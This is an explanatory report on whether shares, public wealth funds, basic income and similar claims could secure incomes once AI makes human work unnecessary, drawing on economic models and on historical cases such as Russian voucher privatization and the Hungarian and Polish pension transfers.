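# Can Assets and Entitlements Secure People's Claims Once Their Work Is No Longer Needed?

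## What would people who cannot sell their work have to rely on?

Most working-age adults live on wages, their own or a relative's. If AI systems and robots came to do nearly all economically valuable work more cheaply than people, most households would lose that income and need a replacement. Economists, AI companies and politicians have proposed several: shares in companies, investment funds that a state owns on its citizens' behalf, cash payments from the state, allowances of computing power, and promises by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those become enormous. People living on any of these would depend on someone else to pay them enough, and to keep paying even after the recipients had no way to force the payer to continue.

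In this report, the Transition is the period in which machines take over nearly all economically valuable work. A non-producer is a person whose work is no longer worth a living wage to any buyer.

No country has been through a Transition, and it may not come. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) treat it as a plausible scenario worth preparing for, but concede that AI's economic effects have so far been disappointing outside a few uses such as coding. The heads of AI companies expect larger effects. Sam Altman of OpenAI writes that the price of labor will fall toward zero, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that people will stay useful for a while, until AI becomes too capable and too cheap (both quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

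### What a wage carries besides money

A job gives people more than pay. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India and grouped workers by their main motivation. A third value the work for its own sake, 23% the company of others, 17% the standing it brings, and 26% the pay and benefits. One worker in five said they would stay in their job even if offered a guaranteed income worth 120% of their salary. Jacobs infers that a basic income may be necessary after large job losses but still not make up for what people lose. His question, however, treated the income as guaranteed. Whether anyone could guarantee it depends on something else that jobs give workers, mostly as a group.

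Labor leverage is the power people have over employers and states because they can withhold work that others need. One bus driver who quits causes the company little trouble, but a strike by all the drivers can shut down a city's buses, and the company bargains with that in mind. A worker whose skills are scarce can have leverage alone. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI could cut the tie between institutions and ordinary people, gives the example of Silicon Valley software firms, which served free meals and did their programmers' laundry to keep them from leaving for competitors.

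States need people in more ways than firms do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists taxes, labor and military service, and adds that every order depends on officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse to carry it out. Most citizens also pay their taxes and obey the law without being forced to, and no government could replace that cooperation with constant coercion. Even a dictator needs guards, and he risks turning them against him if he does too much harm to the people they come from.

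### What makes a claim worth anything

Suppose a retired nurse owns one share in a company that runs a power station. The share gives her a claim, which is a recognized right to receive income, goods or a share of an asset, while the people who run the station keep physical possession of it. If the directors pay every shareholder except her, she can sue, and if the company ignores the judgment, officers of the court can seize its money. The court, backed by the police, is her guarantor, the party that can and will make a payer honor a claim. Her share is worth what a court will enforce, so if the courts stopped hearing cases from people like her, it would be worth nothing, however well the power station was doing.

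The same company's income is split between its staff and its owners. The capital share is the owners' part of income across the whole economy. In the United States, labor's share has stayed near 60% of output for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues, which leaves at most about 40% for owners.

Growiec and colleagues model how full automation would change the division of income between labor and capital. In their model, output comes from physical equipment and the instructions that direct it, which either people or AI can supply. As long as only people can supply some essential instructions, their labor stays scarce and earns a stable share of income, so the capital share settles below one. Once AI can supply every essential instruction, the human contribution becomes a negligible part of the total. Instructions become abundant, equipment (above all computers and robots) becomes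 the bottleneck, and the capital share tends to one. A lasting class of necessary human jobs would therefore preserve wages and some leverage for workers. Even if labor's share of income became very small, it might still be enough to feed a worker if total output were vastly larger.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, uses a shorter argument to conclude that wages fall to zero, but his algebra does not support it. In his first model, the wage equals the extra output that one more worker adds. By his own formula, that quantity rises without limit as firms shed workers, but he writes that it falls to zero. The assumption that AI can substitute for people is what pushes wages down, and Growiec and colleagues state it openly and build it into their equations.

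### Why the leverage might vanish

One argument is that capable AI would make money more powerful just as most people lost the one thing they have to sell, their work. Money now buys talent rather badly, because the best people are rare, hard to recognize, and often care more about their own projects than about an employer's offer. Firms could copy a capable AI at will, so anyone able to pay for the computers would get the talent.

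States would also have less incentive to invest in their people. Since the industrial revolution, a strong state has needed skilled and fairly prosperous people, and rivalry between states has pushed governments toward schools, markets and some freedom. After the Transition, the same rivalry would favor spending on machines instead. A government that needed nobody's work would lack even a feudal lord's interest in keeping his peasants alive and working.

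In Drago and Laine's account, large organizations look after people because people bring in money, as taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. They list schools, roads, safety nets and courts that protect property among the things a state provides because productive citizens repay the expense. If revenue came from AI companies instead, the state would earn no return on its people's skills or health. They infer that governments would face pressure to cut public spending, and that a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not. The nurse relies on the courts as her guarantor, and a government might lose its reason to pay for them, at least where she is concerned.

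Their evidence comes from rentier states, countries that live on oil or minerals and hardly need to tax their people. It is more mixed than the thesis suggests, as they partly acknowledge. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. The two countries had similar resource income per head (a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014), and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the figure in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the use of AI, is therefore wrong to list Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Its advice to pass such taxes before governments lose the incentive does not depend on that error.

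Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers perceive. Rulers buy peace with welfare where revolt is a credible danger. Drago and Laine answer that a state with AI could spot nearly every such threat early and would have less to fear from it. They attribute Norway's success with oil to the stable democracy and competent civil service it already had. The claim that survives these objections is that a state whose income does not come from its citizens has one less reason to look after them, and other reasons may or may not be enough. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's state revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the budgets of AI-rich states to drift toward the oil pattern.

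Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry, but theirs does not depend on anyone deciding to neglect people. In their account, economies and states serve human wants partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human participation. Competition pushes each firm and government to replace people with AI, so human participation disappears, and people's ability to steer then weakens. A government that got its revenue from AI and kept order with automated police could keep holding elections while responding less and less to the results.

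Their point about redistribution matters most for any plan to pay people who no longer work. When the state provides the income that wages used to, it becomes solely responsible for protecting people's interests just as it comes to depend on them less. It also gains economic leverage over citizens, who used to have some over it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in these gradual scenarios, especially their shared assumption that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Trammell and Ho (2026), two economics writers at the research group Epoch AI, object more directly in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They point out that practically every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labor the market values little, especially the old and the disabled, and that no law of nature prevents this from continuing.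 But the people who pay for those transfers today still have bargaining power from their own work, and many of them expect to grow old. The precedent shows that states can support a minority of non-producers, but it doesn't show what happens when nearly everyone is one.

### Five substitutes and the argument behind them

Private capital means assets that people hold in their own names, such as shares, bonds and land. People may buy these assets with savings, or a government may give some to everyone, which is called universal basic capital.

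In a public wealth fund, the state owns the assets and may pay citizens out of the income. Alaska's fund, which began with oil money and holds $85 billion, pays each resident between $1,000 and $3,000 a year, according to ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi*.

A state payment is money that the government raises, mostly through taxes, and gives to individuals. Its best-known form is universal basic income, a regular cash sum paid to everyone without conditions.

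A compute allowance would give every person AI computing capacity to use, sell or give away. Altman floated the idea in 2024 as "universal basic compute" and suggested that people might donate their share to cancer research, TechSpot reported.

A company pledge, or windfall pledge, is a firm's advance promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. OpenAI once had a structure meant to send profits above a limit to the world, but Drago and Laine wrote in 2025 that the company was already working to remove the limit.

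In practice the proposals overlap. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 called for a "Public Wealth Fund", which AI companies would start by donating shares to the American government. Fortune (2026) reported in June that industry sources expected the gift to be between 1% and 5% of each company. Such a gift would not by itself give any citizen a claim. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) noted that income from the government's existing shareholdings goes back to the government with no specified use, and found no rule that would direct AI income to people who lose their jobs.

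Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control they give people over the assets. Recipients of a basic income have no control beyond their votes. A public fund makes the state a shareholder, with a say in company decisions and a right to dividends wherever the company moves. People who own shares directly hold those rights themselves.

American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. That is about $35,000 for each of some 340 million residents. Alaska's dividend in its best years is less than a tenth of that amount per person.

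People who expect such arrangements to secure everyone's living rely, usually without spelling it out, on four premises:

1. Capital income can replace wages, because returns on assets will be large enough to support those who now live by working.
2. Everyone will hold some capital, directly or through a fund or other claim.
3. Holders will escape dilution to the point of insignificance. Dilution is the shrinking of an owner's share because new assets arise that belong to others.
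4. Payers will go on honoring the claims after the holders have lost their labor leverage.

The conclusion needs all four premises. Ample returns do nothing for a family that owns no assets, and ownership today is very uneven. A family with shares in older companies gains little if firms founded during the Transition take most of the growth. Even a large, undiluted holding is of no use if the courts won't enforce the owner's claim. Rapid growth makes it easier to pay people enough, and may by itself make capital income sufficient, but it doesn't guarantee the last premise. That premise faces what economists call a commitment problem, in which a promise isn't credible because whoever makes it will later have the power and the motive to break it. The substitutes also depend on the premises to different degrees. A basic income doesn't require people to own anything, but it depends almost entirely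 on the payer's continued willingness to pay.

### A decent living or a share of output

"Enough" can mean two things. A living-standard claim entitles its holder to a certain level of food, housing, medicine and comfort, while a share claim entitles its holder to a fixed fraction of whatever the economy produces. The two stay close in value for decades when growth is slow, but when the economy grows fast, the share claim becomes worth more than the living-standard claim.

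In an economy that produces $100,000 per person, an inflation-protected payment of $20,000 a year equals 20% of output per head. If output per head doubles every five years, it reaches $1.6 million after twenty years. The payment still buys the same goods, but it now equals only 1.25% of output per head. Growiec and colleagues warn that a payment fixed in money terms would soon become irrelevant, and recommend tying a basic income to total output or to the capital stock. Universal basic capital needs no such adjustment, because its holders own a share of the capital stock itself.

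Whether the smaller fraction matters depends on what people want the claim for. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people keep or even increase their purchasing power but lose their say in where the economy goes, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People with a living-standard claim could still be relatively disempowered. The claim protects them from absolute disempowerment only if it follows the prices of essentials, because AI operations might bid up land, energy and raw materials while other goods became cheap. If payments followed an inflation index that averaged cheap entertainment with expensive land, a recipient could be unable to afford adequate housing even though her measured purchasing power had not fallen.

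The two kinds of claim also burden the payer differently. In the example above, the cost of honoring the living-standard claim falls to a sixteenth of its original size relative to the economy, so even a payer with little goodwill might keep paying it. The relative cost of a share claim never falls. This preserves its holders' economic weight, but it also gives owners a lasting motive to reduce the claim. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own returns.

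## Could people live on capital instead of wages, and can governments hand it out?

If machines did the work, people might live off the capital they own, since a share of the capital stock keeps pace with growth. But most people own very little. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that full automation would leave the families who were richest at the time owning almost everything, unless governments taxed capital heavily.

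Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think he was wrong about the past but that wealth will concentrate this way in the future.

### Hammers, hands and robots

A carpenter gets less use out of a third hammer than out of the first two, because he has only two hands. Labor and capital have been complements in this sense. As rich savers accumulate capital, each extra machine earns them less, while wages rise because workers with more equipment produce more per hour. In developed countries, capital's share of income has mostly stayed between 20% and 40%.

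Economists measure how easily firms swap workers for machines with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. In the standard model, capital's income divided by labor's income varies with (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labor and σ the elasticity. As capital grows relative to labor, this ratio rises if σ is above one and falls if σ is below one.

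Suppose a third of all income goes to capital, and the number of machines grows 100-fold while the number of workers stays the same. Capital's share of income falls to about 0.5% if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, but rises to 83% if it is 2.

Most evidence so far puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor below one. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this result very robust for the United States. Countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, and inventors mostly look for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor is the scarce input. If machines could already produce goods without workers, growth should also have accelerated as machines built more machines, but the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

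Capable robots and AI would remove the shortage of workers, because machines could run, repair and build other machines. The hundredth robot would still be useful, so owners could keep accumulating capital without lowering their returns, and their share of income would approach 100%. Growiec and colleagues reach the same result in a different way, using the model described in the previous section.

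Wages can be well above zero even when capital's share of income is near one. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the average wage quadruples while labor's share of income falls from two thirds to 17%. Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 saying that wages might even be very high after full automation, as they define it. People become non-producers only if machines can do their work for less than it costs people to live.

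The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the capital share would get close to one. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that this happens only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital keeps growing faster than labor without limit. Capital can grow this way only if an additional machine always earns more each year than it loses in value plus the return savers demand. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value in a year, and savers may want 3%, so machines would have to return more than 33% a year however many there already were. Otherwise capital stops accumulating, perhaps with a capital share of 70% or 80%.

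His hurdle is less of an obstacle than it looks. Chips lose value mainly because newer chips do the same work for less. The 33% is a percentage of the machine's price, so the money the machine has to earn falls as the price does. Shortages of land or energy, which he mentions in passing, would be harder to overcome.

### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality as the average gap between the incomes of every possible pair of households, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if all households receive the same income and close to 1 if a single household receives everything. If a tenth of households split all the income equally and the rest got none, it would be 0.9.

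Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. (They first gave 0.83 for wealth, from a UBS report that has since gone offline.) If all income went to owners of capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

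People hold different mixes of assets, though. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households held 54% of all household-owned publicly traded stock, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the bottom half held 1%. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient of 0.9 for these holdings by treating them as equal within each group. Evening out holdings within a group can only lower the coefficient, so 0.9 is a strict minimum, although Trammell and Patel caution that it is not.

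Ordinary savers mostly cannot buy shares in private companies, which held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. Trammell has since played down this problem, telling Patel in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public soon and that savers can still buy most of the market through an index fund, which holds a small stake in every large listed company.

In the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey of family finances, which came out after the essay, 56% of families held stock directly or through funds, down from 58% in 2022, according to The Ritz Herald's *Typical U.S. Family Income Jumps 7 Percent While the Average Falls*. The median holding among those families was $77,400. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19% of families owned shares directly. Median net worth for the poorest quarter of families fell from $3,800 to $1,700,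 according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*.

At a 5% annual return, $77,400 produces $3,870 a year. Replacing the median family income of $82,200 at that rate would take $1.64 million, but the median family's entire net worth, including its home, is $215,900. At today's returns, capital income could therefore replace wages for only a small minority.

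Young people would be in the worst position. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* gives a median net worth of $33,000 for households headed by someone under 35 and $504,000 for those headed by someone 75 or older. People normally close that gap by saving part of their wages. Trammell and Patel expect that without wages, inheritance would decide who owns what, and anyone who spent the family fortune could almost never rebuild it.

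Poor countries face the same problem on a larger scale. Over the past 75 years, they have grown faster on average than rich ones, because imported equipment made their workers much more productive. If robots could do the work anywhere, that advantage would disappear, and a country's relative income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Distributing national capital equally would do little for people in a country with hardly any.

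### Three households without wages

Most American families have their wealth in a house, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely ill-suited to an automated economy. A house doesn't help make computers, robots or energy. Its price doesn't reflect much land either. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buyers pay for the building, which wears out, and for being near other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted to a job.

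Suppose three households each earn $60,000 a year and live in similar homes that would rent for $12,000 a year. The first household rents and has no assets. The second owns its home outright, with $230,000 in equity, the median for American homeowners in 2025. The third rents and has $230,000 in an index fund that pays out 5% a year. All three then lose their wages.

The household without assets has no income. The homeowners have shelter but no money for food, electricity or property tax. The investors receive $11,500, which doesn't quite cover their rent, so at first they are no better off than the homeowners.

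The investors pull ahead of the homeowners if the economy grows fast. If output doubles every five years and the fund's payments keep pace, the investors receive $46,000 after ten years and pass their old wages in the twelfth year. The homeowners still have the same house, now ten years older. They could sell it, but many potential buyers have lost their wages too. A family that began with $77,400 in the fund, the typical holding of stock-owning families today, would need about twenty years to get back to $60,000. These figures assume that the fund keeps its share of the economy as new companies form, which it may not.

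How badly people fare therefore depends on whether returns rise before wages disappear. Trammell thinks they generally would. He told Patel that machines productive enough to automate most work should also bring high interest rates or cheap goods, so that even small savings would buy a lot. This would help the investors in the example, but not the household that has saved nothing. In the model of *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raises total consumption, but poor, low-skilled households consume less than they would have without it, because they have little asset income and their wages remain exposed to automation.

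A house has one advantage over shares. Its owners can live in it without anyone paying them, though they still have to pay any tax on it, while shareholders depend on companies to pay dividends and on courts to make them pay.

### Should governments tax capital or consumption?

Trammell and Patel recommend a high, progressive tax on capital, which countries would have to coordinate worldwide because robot factories could move almost anywhere. They also suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. People seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so taxing inheritances would reduce saving by less than taxing people's capital while they are alive.

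Tom Holden, another economist, replied that what matters is how unequally people consume. According to Zvi's summary in *Dos Capital*, Holden argues that taxing capital in an economy that runs only on capital reduces investment, so governments should tax consumption instead. Someone who owns a billion dollars in shares but lives modestly uses few resources that others could have used. The idea is older than the debate about AI. Econlib (2015) explained that wealth is worth the consumption it will eventually pay for, so a permanent 50% tax on consumption works like a one-time 50% tax on existing wealth.

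Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. They show that as the capital share approaches one, the share of output a government can raise by taxing labor approaches zero. Consumption taxes then become the main source of money for redistribution. A constant consumption tax doesn't penalize saving, because it takes the same proportion whether the owner spends now or later. A tax on ordinary returns to capital plays a supporting role where consumption taxes are hard to collect. It becomes the main tool only if AI systems begin to absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that no human consumes. In a simple version of that case, the best annual tax on the systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at around 4%.

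In January 2026, Trammell and Patel conceded that a flat consumption tax, paid back to everyone in equal amounts, would cause no inefficiency in an economy driven by capital alone. But it wouldn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated, and they want ownership spread out because it brings power as well as income. They also doubt that a state could credibly promise to keep the tax constant. If owners expected a lower rate later, they would put off spending until then.

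Albrecht's main objection is that taxing capital hurts workers. Savers demand a certain return after tax, so when a government taxes capital, they invest less until the return before tax has risen enough to compensate them. Firms end up with fewer machines, and wages fall. The effect is worse when machines and workers can easily replace each other, because firms then cut back sharply on machines as they become more expensive. International agreement wouldn't prevent this, since owners could spend their money instead of investing it.

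This is a strong argument while most people still earn wages, including the years when governments would have to start. It loses force as wages disappear, because a non-producer has no wages to lose. He could still lose from slower growth in the total from which the state pays him. But in an economy that doubles every few years, a small tax could support everyone, so the tax need not slow growth much, as Zvi also points out.

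In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own robots if robots could satisfy every material desire. He also expects people to keep paying for other people's company, art and performances. But robots that could supply everyone would do so only if their owners or a government decided they should.

A tax's effect on who owns wealth depends on what is taxed. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) uses a computer model in which an annual wealth tax lowers the wealth Gini coefficient from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that funds a basic income leaves it almost unchanged. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the difference is what one would expect, because people who spend their monthly payment on rent and food do not become owners.

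### Meade's case for spreading property

The British economist James Meade feared in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) that automated industries would need few workers and that the rest would crowd into badly paid jobs, many as servants to a small class of extremely rich owners.

Meade thought unions or minimum wages could hold pay up but would cause unemployment. Taxes and benefits could even out incomes, he argued, but high tax rates would weaken incentives, and the people on benefits would still own nothing. He thought property mattered for its own sake. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job and doesn't have to please an employer or qualify for help from an official. He therefore favored a "property-owning democracy," in which most people hold substantial capital, combined with partial state ownership that would pay everyone a dividend. To spread property,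 he wanted to tax gifts and bequests according to how much the recipient had already received, to give rich people a reason to leave money to poorer ones.

Part of his argument depends on employers needing workers. Savings give a worker bargaining power because her employer wants her work and she can live without wages for a while. After the Transition, employers would no longer need her work, so her savings would not give her that power. Her property could still keep her independent of officials, as long as the state respected it.

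The economist Alex Imas makes this point in the interview with Patel. If people depend on a monthly check, he says, who is in power matters a great deal, whereas someone who owns shares is an ordinary shareholder. He sees choosing the shares as the main weakness of universal basic capital, since a government might hand out stock in today's leading AI company just before a robotics firm overtook it. The returns also come too slowly to help someone who loses a job in six months. To address the choice of shares, Trammell proposes using a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, to buy a wide range of stocks for everyone. Korinek and Lockwood list universal basic capital among the measures to take before labor income collapses. Growiec and colleagues describe a more direct version, in which large firms would have to transfer part of their market value to a public fund that issued equal "supershares"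 to everyone.

### Trump Accounts

The United States already has a small scheme of this kind, Trump Accounts, which Congress created in the tax law of July 2025. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American citizen born from 2025 through 2028 whose parent or guardian signs them up. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year, and an employer may pay up to $2,500 of that. Contributions began on July 4, 2026.

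The money must go into low-cost funds that track an index of mostly American shares, and nobody may withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. After that, the account follows roughly the rules of an ordinary retirement account, with a tax penalty on most withdrawals before age 59½. Adults get nothing, and children born before 2025 can have an account but don't get the Treasury's $1,000. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $250 to each of 25 million of these children, mostly in areas with lower incomes.

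If the fund earns 7% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years, enough to provide $170 a year at a 5% payout. A family that also puts in the full $5,000 every year ends up with about $173,000, roughly fifty times as much. The scheme gives more children some capital, but families who can already save will gain by far the most. Congress could change that by paying more into the accounts, using the funds and the rule against early withdrawal that already exist.

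Early withdrawal matters because people can sell the capital the state gives them. Trammell and Patel suggest that a government might need to cap how much people may spend each year, so that poorer owners don't use up assets that they and their heirs would have to live on forever. Russia handed out capital without such a limit.

### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian citizen could pay a fee of 25 rubles to collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 rubles. About 144 million of Russia's 148 million people took one. Holders could exchange their vouchers for shares in the company where they worked, bid with them at auctions of other companies' shares, deposit them in an investment fund or sell them for cash. By the time the program ended in mid-1994, privatized firms employed about two thirds of industrial workers.

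Workers and managers had an advantage over everyone else because most firms chose a plan that let employees buy 51% of the voting shares on favorable terms. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised the government, explain in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the reformers granted these terms because managers and workers could otherwise have blocked the plan. Workers and managers ended up with about two thirds of the shares in the average company. People without a job in a valuable firm, such as pensioners, teachers and doctors, had little besides a voucher.

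Many Russians sold their vouchers immediately. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most savings, and few people could judge what a voucher might be worth. Vouchers traded for about $4 to $20. At those prices, all of Russian industry was worth about $12 billion. Several hundred investment funds collected around a third of the vouchers, and some of the funds disappeared with the vouchers they had collected.

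Managers then bought up their workers' shares, often cheaply, from people who had gone months without pay. Companies kept their own lists of shareholders, and in 1994 the managers of the Krasnoyarsk aluminum smelter deleted a foreign investor's large stake from theirs. Controlling owners could also take a company's profits without touching anyone's shares, by selling its oil or metal cheaply to their own firms, as Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova describe in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000). Small shareholders kept their shares but received almost nothing from them.

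The most famous fortunes came from a separate deal for shares that never reached the public through vouchers. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its remaining stakes in the largest companies as security. It didn't repay the loans, and the banks sold the shares, usually to their own affiliates, in auctions they ran themselves. Menatep, a bank run by Mikhail Khodorkovsky, obtained 45% of the oil company Yukos this way for $159 million.

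Trump Accounts would avoid some of these failures. Children cannot sell early, an index fund spreads their money over hundreds of companies, and American courts protect small shareholders far better than Russian courts did in the 1990s. But a ban on selling doesn't protect owners from the government that imposed it.

### Pension accounts in Hungary and Poland

Hungary in 1998 and Poland in 1999 began sending part of workers' compulsory pension contributions to private investment funds, where each member had an account in their own name. Both countries still had to pay existing pensioners, so the diverted contributions left a gap in the state budget.

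In late 2010, Viktor Orbán's government set out to close Hungary's budget gap by moving private pension savings back to the state. Members could keep their savings in a private fund only by declaring in person, by the end of January 2011, that they wanted to stay. The government announced that those who stayed would keep paying contributions but earn no further state pension. Only about 100,000 of about 3 million members stayed. The state gained assets worth about a tenth of a year's national output, used them to pay down debt and cover spending, and reported a budget surplus for 2011. In November 2010 parliament had also removed most of the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on taxes and the budget.

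In February 2014 Poland took over 51.5% of the assets in every private pension account, mainly government bonds worth 153 billion złoty, and canceled the bonds, which cut its official debt by about 9% of national output. The social insurance agency credited members with the same amount and promised to raise it in line with the economy. Members then had four months to ask for part of their future contributions to keep going to the private funds, and about 2.5 million of more than 16 million did. In 2015 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer, ruling that compulsory contributions were public money that had never belonged to the members.

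Both governments replaced the assets they took with a promise of a state pension, so the members did not lose everything. But a state can later cut the pension it promised, and the assets no longer backed the members' claims. The members were mostly working-age voters, and many could have gone on strike, yet neither their votes nor their labor leverage stopped the transfers. People without labor leverage could hardly expect to do better. The Polish ruling is a particular warning for universal basic capital, because a court that treats compulsory savings from workers' own wages as public money could easily treat shares given out by the state the same way.

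## Would today's owners keep their share of a fast-changing economy?

Hungarians and Poles lost their pension accounts because their governments changed the rules. Even if no government did this again and courts enforced every share certificate and title deed, owners could still end up with a tiny part of the economy if most new wealth arose in things they didn't own. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that this would probably happen to humanity as a whole, even if people owned all the capital at the start and the Transition were peaceful. He compares people with Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most capital before the Industrial Revolution but had little economic weight one or two centuries later.

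### Five ways to fall behind

Capital can change form. Before industrialization it mostly meant farmland, which paid a modest and predictable rent. Factories and railways then earned much more, and people who started with little overtook the landowners by building them. In a Transition the new capital might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet. Today's owners would have to switch assets, which costs money and requires knowing what to buy.

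Today's owners could try to buy a little of everything, but Millidge doubts that anyone can. An index fund holds companies that are already on the stock market, while most of the growth in a technological upheaval comes from new companies, and no fund holds a stake in every start-up. Some new companies also hardly need investors. Many early industrialists, for example, borrowed a small sum, bought one factory and paid for the next out of its profits.

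Newcomers also keep part of what they earn with other people's capital. Suppose a field earns a farmer £100 a year after he has paid his costs and fed his family. Landlords know what such a field yields, and plenty of farmers want it, so the rent will be close to £100. A cotton mill on the same field might earn £1,000. The landlord doesn't know that, and the mill owner could build on a neighbor's land instead, so the rent might be £150. The mill owner keeps £850 and puts it into a second mill. To prevent this, landlords would have to charge each newcomer the most he would pay, but they can't know that amount in a new industry. Millidge expects AI agents that do business for themselves to build up capital in the same way.

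Fast growth makes these losses add up sooner. When the economy creates new capital quickly, existing capital soon becomes a small part of the total, and those who gained a small share of the early new capital have more to invest in what comes next.

Finally, owners have little control over the people who run their companies. Managers know the business better than investors do, and an investor with stakes in 500 companies has little reason to study any one of them. Millidge expects this gap to widen when AIs run companies, since they would know more and act faster than any human shareholder. People might lose practical control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

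### How fast a share shrinks

Suppose existing owners lose 1% of their share to newcomers in every round of investment. After n rounds they own 0.99ⁿ of the economy, so they still have 90% after ten rounds, and it takes about 69 rounds to cut their share in half. If they lose 10% each time, their share halves in about 7 rounds and drops below 1% after 44. Millidge thinks the real loss is higher, and that established owners probably keep less than half of the value in each round.

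Millidge doesn't define a round, and the result depends heavily on the definition. A mill owner who builds a new mill doesn't take over anyone's old one, so it is more natural to assume that newcomers take a fraction, λ, of only the new wealth. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests it, the original owners hold W^(−λ) of the economy once it has grown to W times its original size. Their share halves after the economy has doubled 1/λ times, which is 100 doublings at 1%, ten at 10% and two at 50%. If output doubled every five years, that would take 500 years, 50 years or ten years. Nobody has measured λ, but a small value would do the original owners little harm for many generations, while one as large as Millidge guesses would matter within a decade.

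Owners can get richer even as their share of the economy shrinks. If each round the economy doubles and owners lose 10% of their share, then after seven rounds they own 48% of an economy 128 times as large, so they are about 61 times as rich. In Millidge's version of this calculation, owners who lose 10% per round get poorer only if the economy grows by less than about 11% per round. If the loss applies only to new wealth, they never get poorer as long as the economy grows. Millidge accepts this and thinks people would probably live much better than they do now while owning less and less of the total.

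Small owners would also fall behind large ones because they need to live on their capital. Suppose a household spends 5% of its wealth each year, a billionaire spends 1%, and both earn the same return. The ratio of the household's wealth to the billionaire's falls by about 4% a year and halves in 17 years, even if newcomers take no share. Without wages, the typical stock-owning family would have to spend far more than 5%.

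### What happened to Britain's landowners

Landowners did well out of the first century of industrialization. English law gave them the coal under their fields, growing towns paid them ground rents, and railway companies had to buy their land. William Rubinstein, who studied the largest British fortunes in *Men of Property* (1981), found that landowners made up more than half of the country's very rich until about 1880.

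Even so, landowners' share of Britain's capital was shrinking. Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two thirds of that capital in the early eighteenth century and makes up less than 2% now. Most of that fall was dilution in the strict sense, as the country added houses, factories, railways and foreign investments while the amount of land stayed the same. Landowners could have bought more of these new assets, and some did. But family settlements restricted the sale of many estates until the Settled Land Act of 1882 let the current holder sell.

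Absolute losses began in the 1870s, when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat in Britain roughly halved by the mid-1890s. English farm rents fell by about a quarter on average, and by more in the wheat-growing counties. Parliament contributed to these losses by not restoring the tariffs on imported grain that it had repealed in 1846, whereas Germany and France raised theirs to protect their farmers.

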